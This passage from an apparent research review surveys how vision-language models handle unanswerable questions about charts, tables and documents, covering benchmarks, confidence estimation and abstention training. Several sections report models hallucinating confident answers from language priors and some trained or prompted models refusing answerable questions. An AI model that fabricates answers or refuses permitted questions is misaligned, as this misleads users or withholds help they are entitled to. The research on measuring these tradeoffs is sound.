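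### Questions a chart cannot answer

Some questions can't be answered even from an undamaged chart. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,062 questions about charts from research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and reference answers, and experts checked them. Of these questions, 269 have nothing to do with the chart, 344 ask for information it doesn't contain, 210 contradict it, and 239 are normal. The models answered without a list of options, and GPT-4o marked whether each response contained a hallucination.

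| Model | Irrelevant | Missing information | Contradictory | Normal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1% | 69.8% | 19.1% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 58.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 67.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.2% | 16.0% | 9.1% | 79.9% | 27.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.4% | 6.4% | 0% | 41.8% | 12.3% |

GPT-5-mini had the best score of any model on normal questions but one of the worst on the others. It declined more than half of the questions on SimpleQA, so its caution about obscure facts didn't carry over to charts. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 34.4% overall with the standard reasoning setting and 34.5% with the high one, and Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result for text.

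The overall scores can mislead because 77% of the questions are unanswerable. A model that rejected every question as unanswerable could score about 77%, well above any model tested. If we give the answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 53% and GPT-5 scores 46%, which cuts Qwen's lead from 20 points to 7. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected answerable questions, so it isn't clear whether Qwen's lower score on those came from misreading charts or from rejecting too many of them.

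Results on the irrelevant questions are also harder to interpret than the rest. A model might correctly answer a question unrelated to the chart from general knowledge, and a user might prefer that to being told that the chart doesn't contain the answer. The contradictory questions give better evidence of a fault, because it can't help anyone for a model to accept a false premise about a chart it has been shown.

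*CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses more varied material. Its 1,341 charts come from 99 sources and include dashboards and infographics. People wrote or revised the 1,948 questions. Some questions relate to the chart's topic but can't be answered from it, such as one about the total number of hospital admissions on a day for which the chart lacks that figure. Based on the published scores, about 19% of the questions, or roughly 370, are of this kind.

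| Model | Other questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4% | 63.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 50.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.1% | 29.0% |
| TinyChart | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| ChartGemma | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| ChartInstruct | 6.0% | 0% |

The last three models were trained specifically for charts. A score of 0.3% means a single correct response among the roughly 370 unanswerable questions. Masry and colleagues suggest that these models have overfitted to particular kinds of chart and question, which would also explain their low scores on the other questions. *CHAOS* (2025), a study of damaged and unusual charts, similarly found that chart models fine-tuned from general ones invented more visual content than those trained on charts from the start. It suggests that the fine-tuned models' heavy use of synthetic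 charts may be the cause. If nearly every training question has an answer, chart tuning would teach a model to guess, as ordinary instruction tuning does, though neither study tested this directly.

InternVL2.5-8B scored 54% on ChartQAPro's unanswerable questions, but only 6% on ChartHal's questions about missing information. The two sets contain different charts and questions, but a gap this large suggests that the answer format matters too. ChartQAPro expects the single word "Unanswerable", while ChartHal requires the model to explain in its own words that the question can't be answered. A model's abstention rate on one chart benchmark is therefore a weak guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

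### Documents with the answer to a different question

Long documents pose a further difficulty because they may contain all the words in a question but not the answer. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, build the VRD-UQA benchmark around this problem. They take answerable questions about multi-page documents and replace a name, date or other entity in the question with another of the same type from elsewhere in the document.

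For example, suppose a report gives sales in France in a table on page 3 and mentions a new office in Spain on page 9. Changing "What were sales in France?" to "What were sales in Spain?" gives a natural question that can't be answered from the report. A model can find both a mention of Spain and a sales figure, so it has to notice that the figure isn't for Spain.

The replacement can come from a different kind of element, such as a table instead of a paragraph, or from a different position or page, so Napolitano and colleagues can compare which kinds of swap mislead models most. They also tested whether it helps to supply the document's text, select the relevant pages, or tell the model that the question may be unanswerable. They report that the 12 models they tested have clear limitations in detecting unanswerable questions, both on single pages and across whole documents. Another vision-language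 model checked that the altered questions were unanswerable, so some may have an answer that it missed.

To save computation, some systems first look at a reduced version of each page and then enlarge the parts that seem relevant. *InSight-doc* (2026), which proposes such a system, warns that missing visual detail may raise the risk of hallucination, and therefore also tests the system on the unanswerable questions in two existing benchmarks, DUDE and MMLongBench-Doc. When such a system answers that the document doesn't say, it may only have failed to enlarge the right part. Similarly, the model in *EarthRecord* sometimes abstained before it had looked at an image.

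### Confidence about financial charts

The tests so far show whether a model declines to answer, but a business that uses a model to read charts may prefer a confidence score for each answer. It can then accept the answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of producing such a score, using five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and three financial benchmarks, one of which has English and Chinese versions. Average accuracy ranged from 61% on FinChart-Bench to 35% on the Chinese questions.

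Three of the seven methods use only prompts. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, and Self-Probing both ask the model to judge its own answer. The third combines the model's confidence across several wordings of the question. The other four methods are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 questions about natural photographs and applied them unchanged to financial images.

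The vision-language models stayed frozen, so a probe gives the business a score but doesn't teach the models to hedge, state a confidence or decline. A user who sees only the answer doesn't benefit from that score. These results show how much usable information the models contain, rather than how well anyone has trained them to express it.

The table gives ECE and then AUROC for two of the prompting methods and two of the probes.

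| Method | FinMME | FinChart-Bench | MME-Finance, English | MME-Finance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Probing | 0.501 / 0.612 | 0.348 / 0.576 | 0.491 / 0.623 | 0.581 / 0.604 |
| P(True) | 0.349 / 0.658 | 0.285 / 0.650 | 0.325 / 0.737 | 0.353 / 0.774 |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.230 / 0.616 | 0.043 / 0.621 | 0.124 / 0.589 | 0.180 / 0.506 |
| BICR (probe) | 0.086 / 0.685 | 0.149 / 0.590 | 0.138 / 0.619 | 0.137 / 0.572 |

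Self-Probing gave confidence scores above 0.8 to 87–94% of the models' errors. On FinMME, where 58 of every 100 answers were wrong, a business that used Self-Probing and accepted every answer scored above 0.8 would accept about 50 of those 58 errors. P(True) gave scores above 0.8 to 35–47% of errors, and BICR to only 2–12%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that good calibration is rarer than good ranking, and that only the trained probes give scores suitable for a threshold. The first point is well supported, but the second is too strong. On the Chinese questions, InternalInspector had an AUROC of 0.506, so its scores could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones at any threshold. P(True) had the best AUROC on both versions of MME-Finance. Its scores were much too high, but a business with a few hundred marked answers could correct them without changing their order, as Chaudhry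 and colleagues did for text. The probes' advantage is that they need no marked financial answers.

No method was best across all 20 combinations of model and test set. P(True) had the highest AUROC in eight, BICR in five, and four other methods led in the rest. A developer would have to compare the methods on the particular model and type of question.

BICR compares the model's internal state when given the real figure with its state when given a blank one, much as VL-Calibration compares an image with a masked version. It was the only method whose confidence fell when the model had answered without using the figure, which matters especially for charts. Such answers are dangerous in finance because the model can produce a plausible share price from memory or from the wording of the question.

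Even with the best confidence scores, people still had to do most of the work. If the business allowed at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, it could accept almost none of the model's answers. With a looser limit, it could automate a useful share of the easiest test set but very little of the hardest. Better confidence scores can identify which answers are reliable, but few are reliable enough to accept when the model gets more than half of the questions wrong.

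### Tables supplied as text

Research on models' confidence about tables often uses text rather than images. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, gave five language models tables in text formats such as Markdown and HTML, so the models didn't have to find rows and columns in a picture or read a faint digit. Their mistakes came from things like choosing the wrong column or adding values when they should have counted them.

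On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, the models got 66% to 76% right but stated average confidences of 89% to 99.5%, and their ECE ranged from 0.23 to 0.30. Voss describes this as much worse than on ordinary text questions, for which he cites values of about 0.10 to 0.15. But the untuned models that Seo and colleagues tested had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.54 on text, so calibration isn't clearly worse on tables.

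Voss proposes a check that works only for structured data. He writes the same table in four formats, asks the model the same question once with each, and uses the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. If the model answers 42 with Markdown, HTML and CSV but 37 with JSON, its confidence in 42 is 0.75. The table's content never changes, so any disagreement must come from how the model handles the format.

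For DeepSeek-V3, this lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.124 and raised AUROC from 0.543 to 0.753. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.088, but AUROC also fell, from 0.812 to 0.776, because that model's stated confidence was already informative. On the harder TableBench test, agreement between formats and agreement between repeated samples both separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' judgments of their own answers.

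The method doesn't train the model, and a model that picks the same wrong column in every format will look certain. The method also needs the table's contents as text. A system that starts with a scanned table would first have to transcribe it, and a transcription error would appear in all four formats, so the model's answers could agree perfectly on a number that was never in the document.

### Training a model to leave a gap

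The clearest example of training for this kind of image comes from transcription. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to leave out characters it can't read on identity cards, receipts and invoices. The researchers made 2,000 training examples and 400 test examples by damaging images with blur, low contrast and covered areas, and recording which characters were still legible.

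The training has two stages. First, the researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL on written chains of reasoning about damaged text. GPT-4o helps to turn each image into a description, and DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, reasons from the description. Then they use GRPO with a reward that depends on the state of each character:

- The model should copy a clear character exactly.
- It should mark a damaged character as damaged, but still include it if a person could recognise it.
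- It should replace an unreadable character with a space.

In their example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, a damaged but recognisable "e", and an unreadable "t" and "i". The model should write the "e" and leave a gap for the "ti". Abstaining on individual characters lets the user keep everything the model could read instead of losing the whole line.

Anyone can tell that the missing letters in the example are "ti", so they are recoverable in Oamen and colleagues' sense. He and colleagues want the model to report only what is visible, because a model that completes patterns would also invent digits in an identity number. That rule is sensible for transcription, but a model trained with this reward might also refuse to estimate the second bar in the museum chart. A reward for charts would have to give credit for good inferences as well as for leaving unreadable parts blank.

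They report that their 7-billion-parameter model was about 28 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on their benchmark, with no significant loss on standard tasks. The benchmark scores legible and damaged characters separately, so a model couldn't do well by leaving everything blank. But the training and test images share the same kinds of simulated damage, and GPT-4o wasn't trained to mark it in the required way, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with the task. Real damage is also less regular than simulated damage. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which studies historical documents from Uruguay, warns that relying on language priors may hurt models on badly degraded pages, even though it helps them on the clean, modern documents that dominate benchmarks.

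The evidence for tables is less direct, because He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, train on natural photographs and then test on a benchmark that includes tables. Their work starts from the finding that open models often answer questions they can identify as unanswerable. When asked whether a photograph contained enough evidence for a question, the models identified 78% of the unanswerable cases, but they declined only 11% when simply asked the question. The same pattern appears in text models that register a problem internally but still answer.

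Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before it reasons or responds. One part of the loss trains a classifier on the internal layers where the two cases are easiest to tell apart. Another acts on the scores that the model gives to the two letters:

loss = max(0, γ − s(score of A − score of U))

Here s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is the lead the correct letter should have. Suppose γ is 2 and A leads by 0.5 on an unanswerable question. The loss is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and it reaches zero only when U leads by 2. Another term makes the correct explanation and response more likely after the correct letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway.

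This raised the share of correct decisions by a model with 3 billion parameters from 57% to 86% on their photographs, half of which came with unanswerable questions. The same model had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53.3% on *TUBench* (2024), the benchmark that includes tables. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, scored 1.1 points lower.

The average doesn't show how well Rep2Act handles tables, and He and Chen found a flaw in the tables themselves. TUBench makes a table question unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that saw only the image could tell which tables went with unanswerable questions more than 99% of the time. A model could therefore do well by declining whenever it sees an empty cell, even if the question concerns a different row. TUBench's developers also made control images by hiding details that the question doesn't need, and models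 did significantly better on these than on the unanswerable questions. Such controls for every table would show whether a trained model had checked the cell that matters.

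## Why training of this kind lags for images and charts

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) describes abstention as well studied for text but "underexplored" for models that combine text and images. This is truer for some kinds of image than for others.

Training of this kind no longer lags for everyday photographs. Chandu and colleagues and He and Chen trained models to decline to answer, and MMBoundary trains them to attach a confidence to each sentence. *HumblePRM* (2026) trains models to abstain when an image is ambiguous. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers four more methods in its related work, including one that adds calibration and abstention to a reinforcement-learning reward. *EmoCaliber* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence about the emotion in a picture.

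Some of this training has used mathematical diagrams. VL-Calibration trains models' stated confidence on visual reasoning problems, and *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes geometry problems in its training data. *TUBench* has geometry diagrams that lack a detail needed for the solution, but uses them only for testing.

Many tests measure how well models express uncertainty about charts, tables and documents, but very little work trains them to do it. The clearest exception trains a model to leave gaps when it transcribes damaged documents. No method that trains a model to abstain or state its confidence on charts seems to have appeared by late 2026, although one could easily have escaped notice.

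| Kind of image | Training to decline | Training to state confidence | Tests with unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Several methods | Several methods | Many |
| Mathematical diagrams | None found | At least two methods | Few |
| Charts, tables and documents | Transcription only | None found | Many |

A good explanation has to account for this order as well as for the delay behind text.

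### Benchmarks in which every question has an answer

Training or testing abstention requires questions that a model should decline to answer. Text researchers had many of these by 2018, when *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to the reading test SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones, and a strong system's F1 score fell from 86% on the old version to 66% on the new one. Chart models are still usually evaluated on fixed sets of chart, question and answer, as *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out. ChartQAPro and ChartHal, which include unanswerable questions, date from 2025.

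VizWiz, which includes unanswerable questions that blind people asked about photos they had taken, appeared in 2018, so photographs had suitable questions as early as text did. Charts have had them since 2025, but little training has followed. A lack of benchmarks may explain why training for charts was delayed at first, but it explains less and less of why the delay continues.

Newer benchmarks catch errors that older ones missed. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, which is built from 4,500 photographs with labelled objects and relations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 41,843 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers checked each one by hand and deleted 45%, leaving 22,831. Each question has four concrete options and "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. In one example, a model counts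 one sandwich on a table that holds only a loaf of bread.

A model that never chose "None of the above" could still score 85%, more than the 77% of the best of the 27 models tested. Accuracy therefore says little about this skill. A better measure compares the share of questions where the model chooses "None of the above" correctly (H) with the share where it does so wrongly (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

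Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, and choosing the option more often doesn't by itself raise d′. The last column below gives d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Model | "None" when correct (H) | "None" when wrong (F) | Accuracy on other questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 4.9% | 79.8% | 1.72 |
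| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 4.7% | 81.6% | 1.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 47.4% | 6.0% | 78.6% | 1.49 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 3.1% | 78.4% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 34.6% | 1.6% | 83.0% | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 3.2% | 79.0% | 1.39 |
| Cambrian-8B | 65.3% | 28.6% | 53.9% | 0.96 |

Cambrian identifies the most questions with no right option, but mainly because it chooses "None of the above" so often. Qwen3-VL-235B identifies only a third of these questions, yet it distinguishes them from questions with a right option about as well as the Gemini models do. Its main problem is that its threshold for choosing "None of the above" is too high.

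Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options much more reliably than models do. On the same questions, five annotators chose "None of the above" in 67.5% of the cases where it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But they also chose it in 7.6% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 3.3% for the model. Both sets of rates give a d′, a measure of how well the two kinds of case are told apart, of about 1.9, so most of the difference could come from the annotators' greater readiness to reject the options. The sample is also small, because each annotator answered only eight questions where "None of the above" was correct.

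Choosing "None of the above" asserts that the other four options are wrong, which is not quite the same as abstaining, so a model that can't see well enough to judge them has no suitable choice. A clearer test of missing evidence used random noise in place of the photographs. Twenty open models chose "None of the above" 54% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 91%. When asked about the sky in one of these noise images, Qwen2.5-VL answered "Grey", which must have come from a language prior.

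MM-AQA, a benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues, also covers documents. It has 553 questions from the science and engineering parts of MMMU and 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. They made a little under half of these unanswerable with 22 kinds of change, such as masking part of a diagram, hiding a page, distorting a table column or adding a contradictory caption. They first worked out what each question depends on, so that the change would remove evidence the answer needs. The table shows the effect of replacing an ordinary prompt with a strict one that sets out the consequences of wrong answers.

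| Model | MMMU, unanswerable questions declined | MMMU, answerable questions right | Documents, unanswerable questions declined | Documents, answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

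Under the ordinary prompt, the models answered nearly every question. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer made them abstain much more often. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these systems declined 77% to 95% of the unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on the answerable ones fell to between 36% and 47%. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training to abstain, rather than better prompts or more agents. They may be right, but they didn't test this by training a model.

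The quality check may have slightly inflated the scores. Two vision-language models from the same families as those being tested both had to classify a changed question as unanswerable, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. The check therefore favours questions whose flaws such models can recognise when asked to look for them.

Some other benchmarks would be poor training material because a model can spot the unanswerable questions without comparing image and text. According to *Dr. No* (2026), MM-UPD makes questions unanswerable by removing the correct option, supplying options that don't fit the question, or asking a question that doesn't fit the image. A model can detect the second kind from the text alone. When He and Chen trained a small classifier on a model's representation of the text without the image, it identified the unanswerable questions in MM-UPD with 90% accuracy.

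Removing such clues can eliminate most of the generated questions. He and Chen started with 30,386 for their own photograph set. Filtering out those whose wording gave the answer away left 8,357, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable. Another model then checked these against the photographs, and only 926 passed. Even training on this cleaner set did not carry over well to TUBench, where the trained 3-billion-parameter model correctly chose between answering and declining 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% before training.

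### Missing labels for what a model sees

Marking an answer right or wrong doesn't reveal whether the model read the image correctly, so VL-Calibration has to use substitute labels. HumblePRM gives some evidence that better labels would help. It compares a reward for the final answer with rewards for each step of the reasoning. On images with clear evidence, the two worked about equally well. But on 931 questions from a filtered safety benchmark, the model trained with step rewards declined to answer because of visual ambiguity 61.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the untrained model and 48.3% for the model trained on final answers.

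*HumblePRM* attributes the difference to the final-answer reward, which is equally low for a model that overlooks the ambiguity and one that notices it but answers anyway. This explanation is plausible, but these questions come from safety research, where models have other reasons to decline, so the result may not carry over to ordinary questions about photographs.

A chart drawn from a known table is much easier to label. If the table gives the second bar as 50,000, a program can check whether the model read it as 50,000. The table behind a published chart is often unavailable, but Jiang and colleagues show how to reconstruct one:

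1. A vision-language model writes down the chart's data and the code to draw it.
2. It compares the redrawn chart with the original and corrects the code, up to five times. People review the difficult cases.
3. A program changes the data and draws ten new versions of the chart.
4. Another program calculates the answer to the question from each new set of data.

They did this for 440 questions from three chart benchmarks, after excluding 22 whose charts they couldn't reproduce reliably. Nine proprietary models averaged 56.7% on the original charts from ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three, and 57.1% on redrawn charts with the same data. Redrawing therefore did little harm, but changing the data lowered their accuracy to 44.7%. On ChartQA, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.6%, and on CharXiv it rose slightly.

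Jiang and colleagues change values but don't delete them, and they don't train a model. Using their method to teach abstention is therefore an inference from their work, and its benefit is untested. It could work as follows. Suppose a table gives four museums 30,000, 50,000, 70,000 and 40,000 visitors. A program deletes the fourth value and redraws the chart without that bar. It then fills the missing cell with many possible values and recalculates each answer:

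- The difference between the first two museums is always 20,000, so the model should answer.
- The total changes with the missing value, so the model should decline or give the total for the other three.
- The busiest museum could be the third or the fourth, so the model should say that it can't tell.

The same damaged chart produces both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it sees a gap. He and Chen found that TUBench's tables allow this shortcut. The drawing code could also remove a printed number but keep its bar, in which case the model should estimate the value from the axis.

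The developer would still have to decide whether to reward a hedged guess. ChartHal, by Wang and colleagues, uses one grading instruction that accepts a guess presented as speculation and another that counts any guess as wrong. Charts redrawn after deleting data from their tables are also cleaner than many real ones, so a model might learn to notice missing bars but not a badly scanned axis. A contract or a form may have no underlying table to delete data from.

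A lack of labels helps explain why training on photographs is difficult, but if that were the whole explanation, charts should have come first, and they came last. Researchers may have prioritized accuracy. The earlier chart training that Jiang and colleagues review mostly aims to improve reading and reasoning, and six open models averaged only 27.5% on ChartMuseum. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because abstention is most useful when a model is often wrong.

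### When a model registers missing evidence but still answers

Perhaps models can't tell when an image lacks the evidence needed to answer a question, which would leave training little to build on. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 matched pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version, built from short simulated videos about physics. In half of the pairs, the answerable video shows the outcome, while the other video hides the crucial moment behind a wall or stops before the outcome of a chaotic process such as tumbling dice. The other half keep the full video and change the question to one without an answer, such as the weight of a colour.

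They score a model by:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable − abstention on answerable)

Accuracy is measured on the answerable videos. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models under an ordinary prompt. It answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly, and abstained on 1.5% of them and 49% of the unanswerable ones. These averages give 0.63 × (0.49 − 0.015) = 0.30. The published score, which averages over four sets of pairs, is 0.292.

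The models' internal states seem to contain information about whether a question is answerable that their answers don't reflect. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases in one set, then tested it on another. The best AUROC was 0.91, for a classifier trained on videos with a wall and tested on impossible questions about fully visible videos. A classifier that had only learned to detect walls couldn't have done this. Results were similar when they used only the cases in which the model had answered when it should have abstained.

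However, the AUROC of 0.91 was the highest among the 12 combinations of training and test set, and the lowest was 0.57. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best internal layer for each combination.

Instructing models to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient also brought out much of this ability. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5's abstention rate rose from 9% to 57% on unanswerable cases, but only from 0.4% to 1.9% on answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similarly selective in MM-AQA, where the published rates imply that, under the strict prompt, it declined about 5% of the answerable MMMU questions and 42% of the unanswerable ones.

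The HumbleBench results are less encouraging. Across 20 open models, a cautious prompt raised the share of correct "None of the above" choices from 25.7% to 37.4%, but it also raised the share of wrong ones from 5.2% to 11.2%, and average d′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02. The prompt made the models more willing to reject the options but no better at judging when to do so. Most of these models are small and older, and may have less of an uncertainty signal for a prompt to bring out. In He and Chen's study, three proprietary models asked directly whether a question was answerable caught 95% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 32% of the answerable ones.

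In TRAPSBench, models noticed a flaw in the question about four times as readily as missing evidence in the video (the median across models), but this gap differed greatly between the two kinds of video. In the chaotic scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 58% of impossible questions and 10% of questions with missing evidence. In the scenes with a wall, it abstained on 18% and 13%. A question about the weight of a colour is absurd by itself, whereas a video that stops early contains no obvious sign that anything is missing.

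Madhusudhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in still images. With a strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the questions they had rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but only 26.2% of those whose image was partly masked or cropped. For documents, it declined 86.4% of questions when the evidence had been removed and 37.6% when a caption or unit contradicted the evidence. Models therefore do worst when the image still looks usable, which is common with charts, where a label can be unreadable even though its bar is clear.

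These findings suggest that training has a signal to build on, at least for photographs and simulated videos. They explain why models answer too readily, but not why researchers have been slow to train them not to, and if anything they make that delay harder to justify.

### What post-training does to abstention

When a model detects that evidence is missing but answers anyway, He and Chen suspect that its earlier instruction tuning and preference training are the cause, much as Kalai and colleagues do for text.

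*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that post-training can change this behaviour. The researchers trained three open models on 10,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning and three forms of preference training (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). They tested the models on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 new images. The questions lacked context, had false premises, described something vaguely or asked for a subjective judgement. The table shows the share of these questions that each model declined without added instructions.

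| Model | Before | Supervised | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

Getting a vision-language model to decline is evidently not hard. The method matters a great deal, and its effect can vary by model. DPO had a very large effect on Qwen but a small one on InternVL3-8B. Up to 33% of a trained model's responses also combined refusal language with an attempt to answer, which leaves the user unsure whether to rely on the answer.

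It is less clear whether the models learned to decline the right questions. None of them refused to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU didn't change detectably, but requests for a description are among the easiest to recognise as answerable. The researchers didn't test specific, answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones, such as what colour a partly hidden car is, which the models would be most likely to decline by mistake.

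Asking the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests changed refusals by −2 to +13 points, so the effect depended on what the instruction said, not just on having one. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for the InternVL models but raised them by 15 for Qwen. Even where the overall refusal rate barely changed, many individual questions switched between an answer and a refusal.

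Suresh and colleagues also shifted the models' internal activations towards their average on questions the models had naturally refused, without changing the models' weights. This raised refusals by 1 to 15 points, while random shifts of the same size did not reliably raise them. Abstention therefore depends partly on an internal tendency to refuse, which a developer can strengthen without improving the model's judgement of the evidence.

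All of this concerns training that the researchers added, so it shows that post-training can change abstention, but not that the developers' own post-training suppressed it. Showing suppression would require comparing checkpoints from before and after each post-training stage, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for text with Tülu 3.

HumbleBench allows a rough comparison because it includes two reasoning models and the models they came from. R1-Onevision correctly chose "None of the above" more often than Qwen2.5-VL (36.8% against 32.3%), and LLaVA-CoT did so more often than Llama 3.2 (26.7% against 10.2%). Both reasoning models also chose it wrongly more often, and their d′, calculated from the published rates, was lower than that of the original models (1.09 against 1.39 for R1-Onevision, and 1.10 against 1.24 for LLaVA-CoT). The extra training made these two models more likely to reject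 the options but somewhat worse at judging when to do so. In TRAPSBench, reasoning increased abstention for Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for Qwen3-VL, so its effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

For images as for text, raising abstention is of little use without knowing how many correct answers are lost as a result. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* limits the share of correct answers that the system may withhold, then seeks as many correct abstentions as possible within that limit. Applying this method to charts would require both answerable and unanswerable questions about similarly damaged images. Redrawing charts from a table could supply these.
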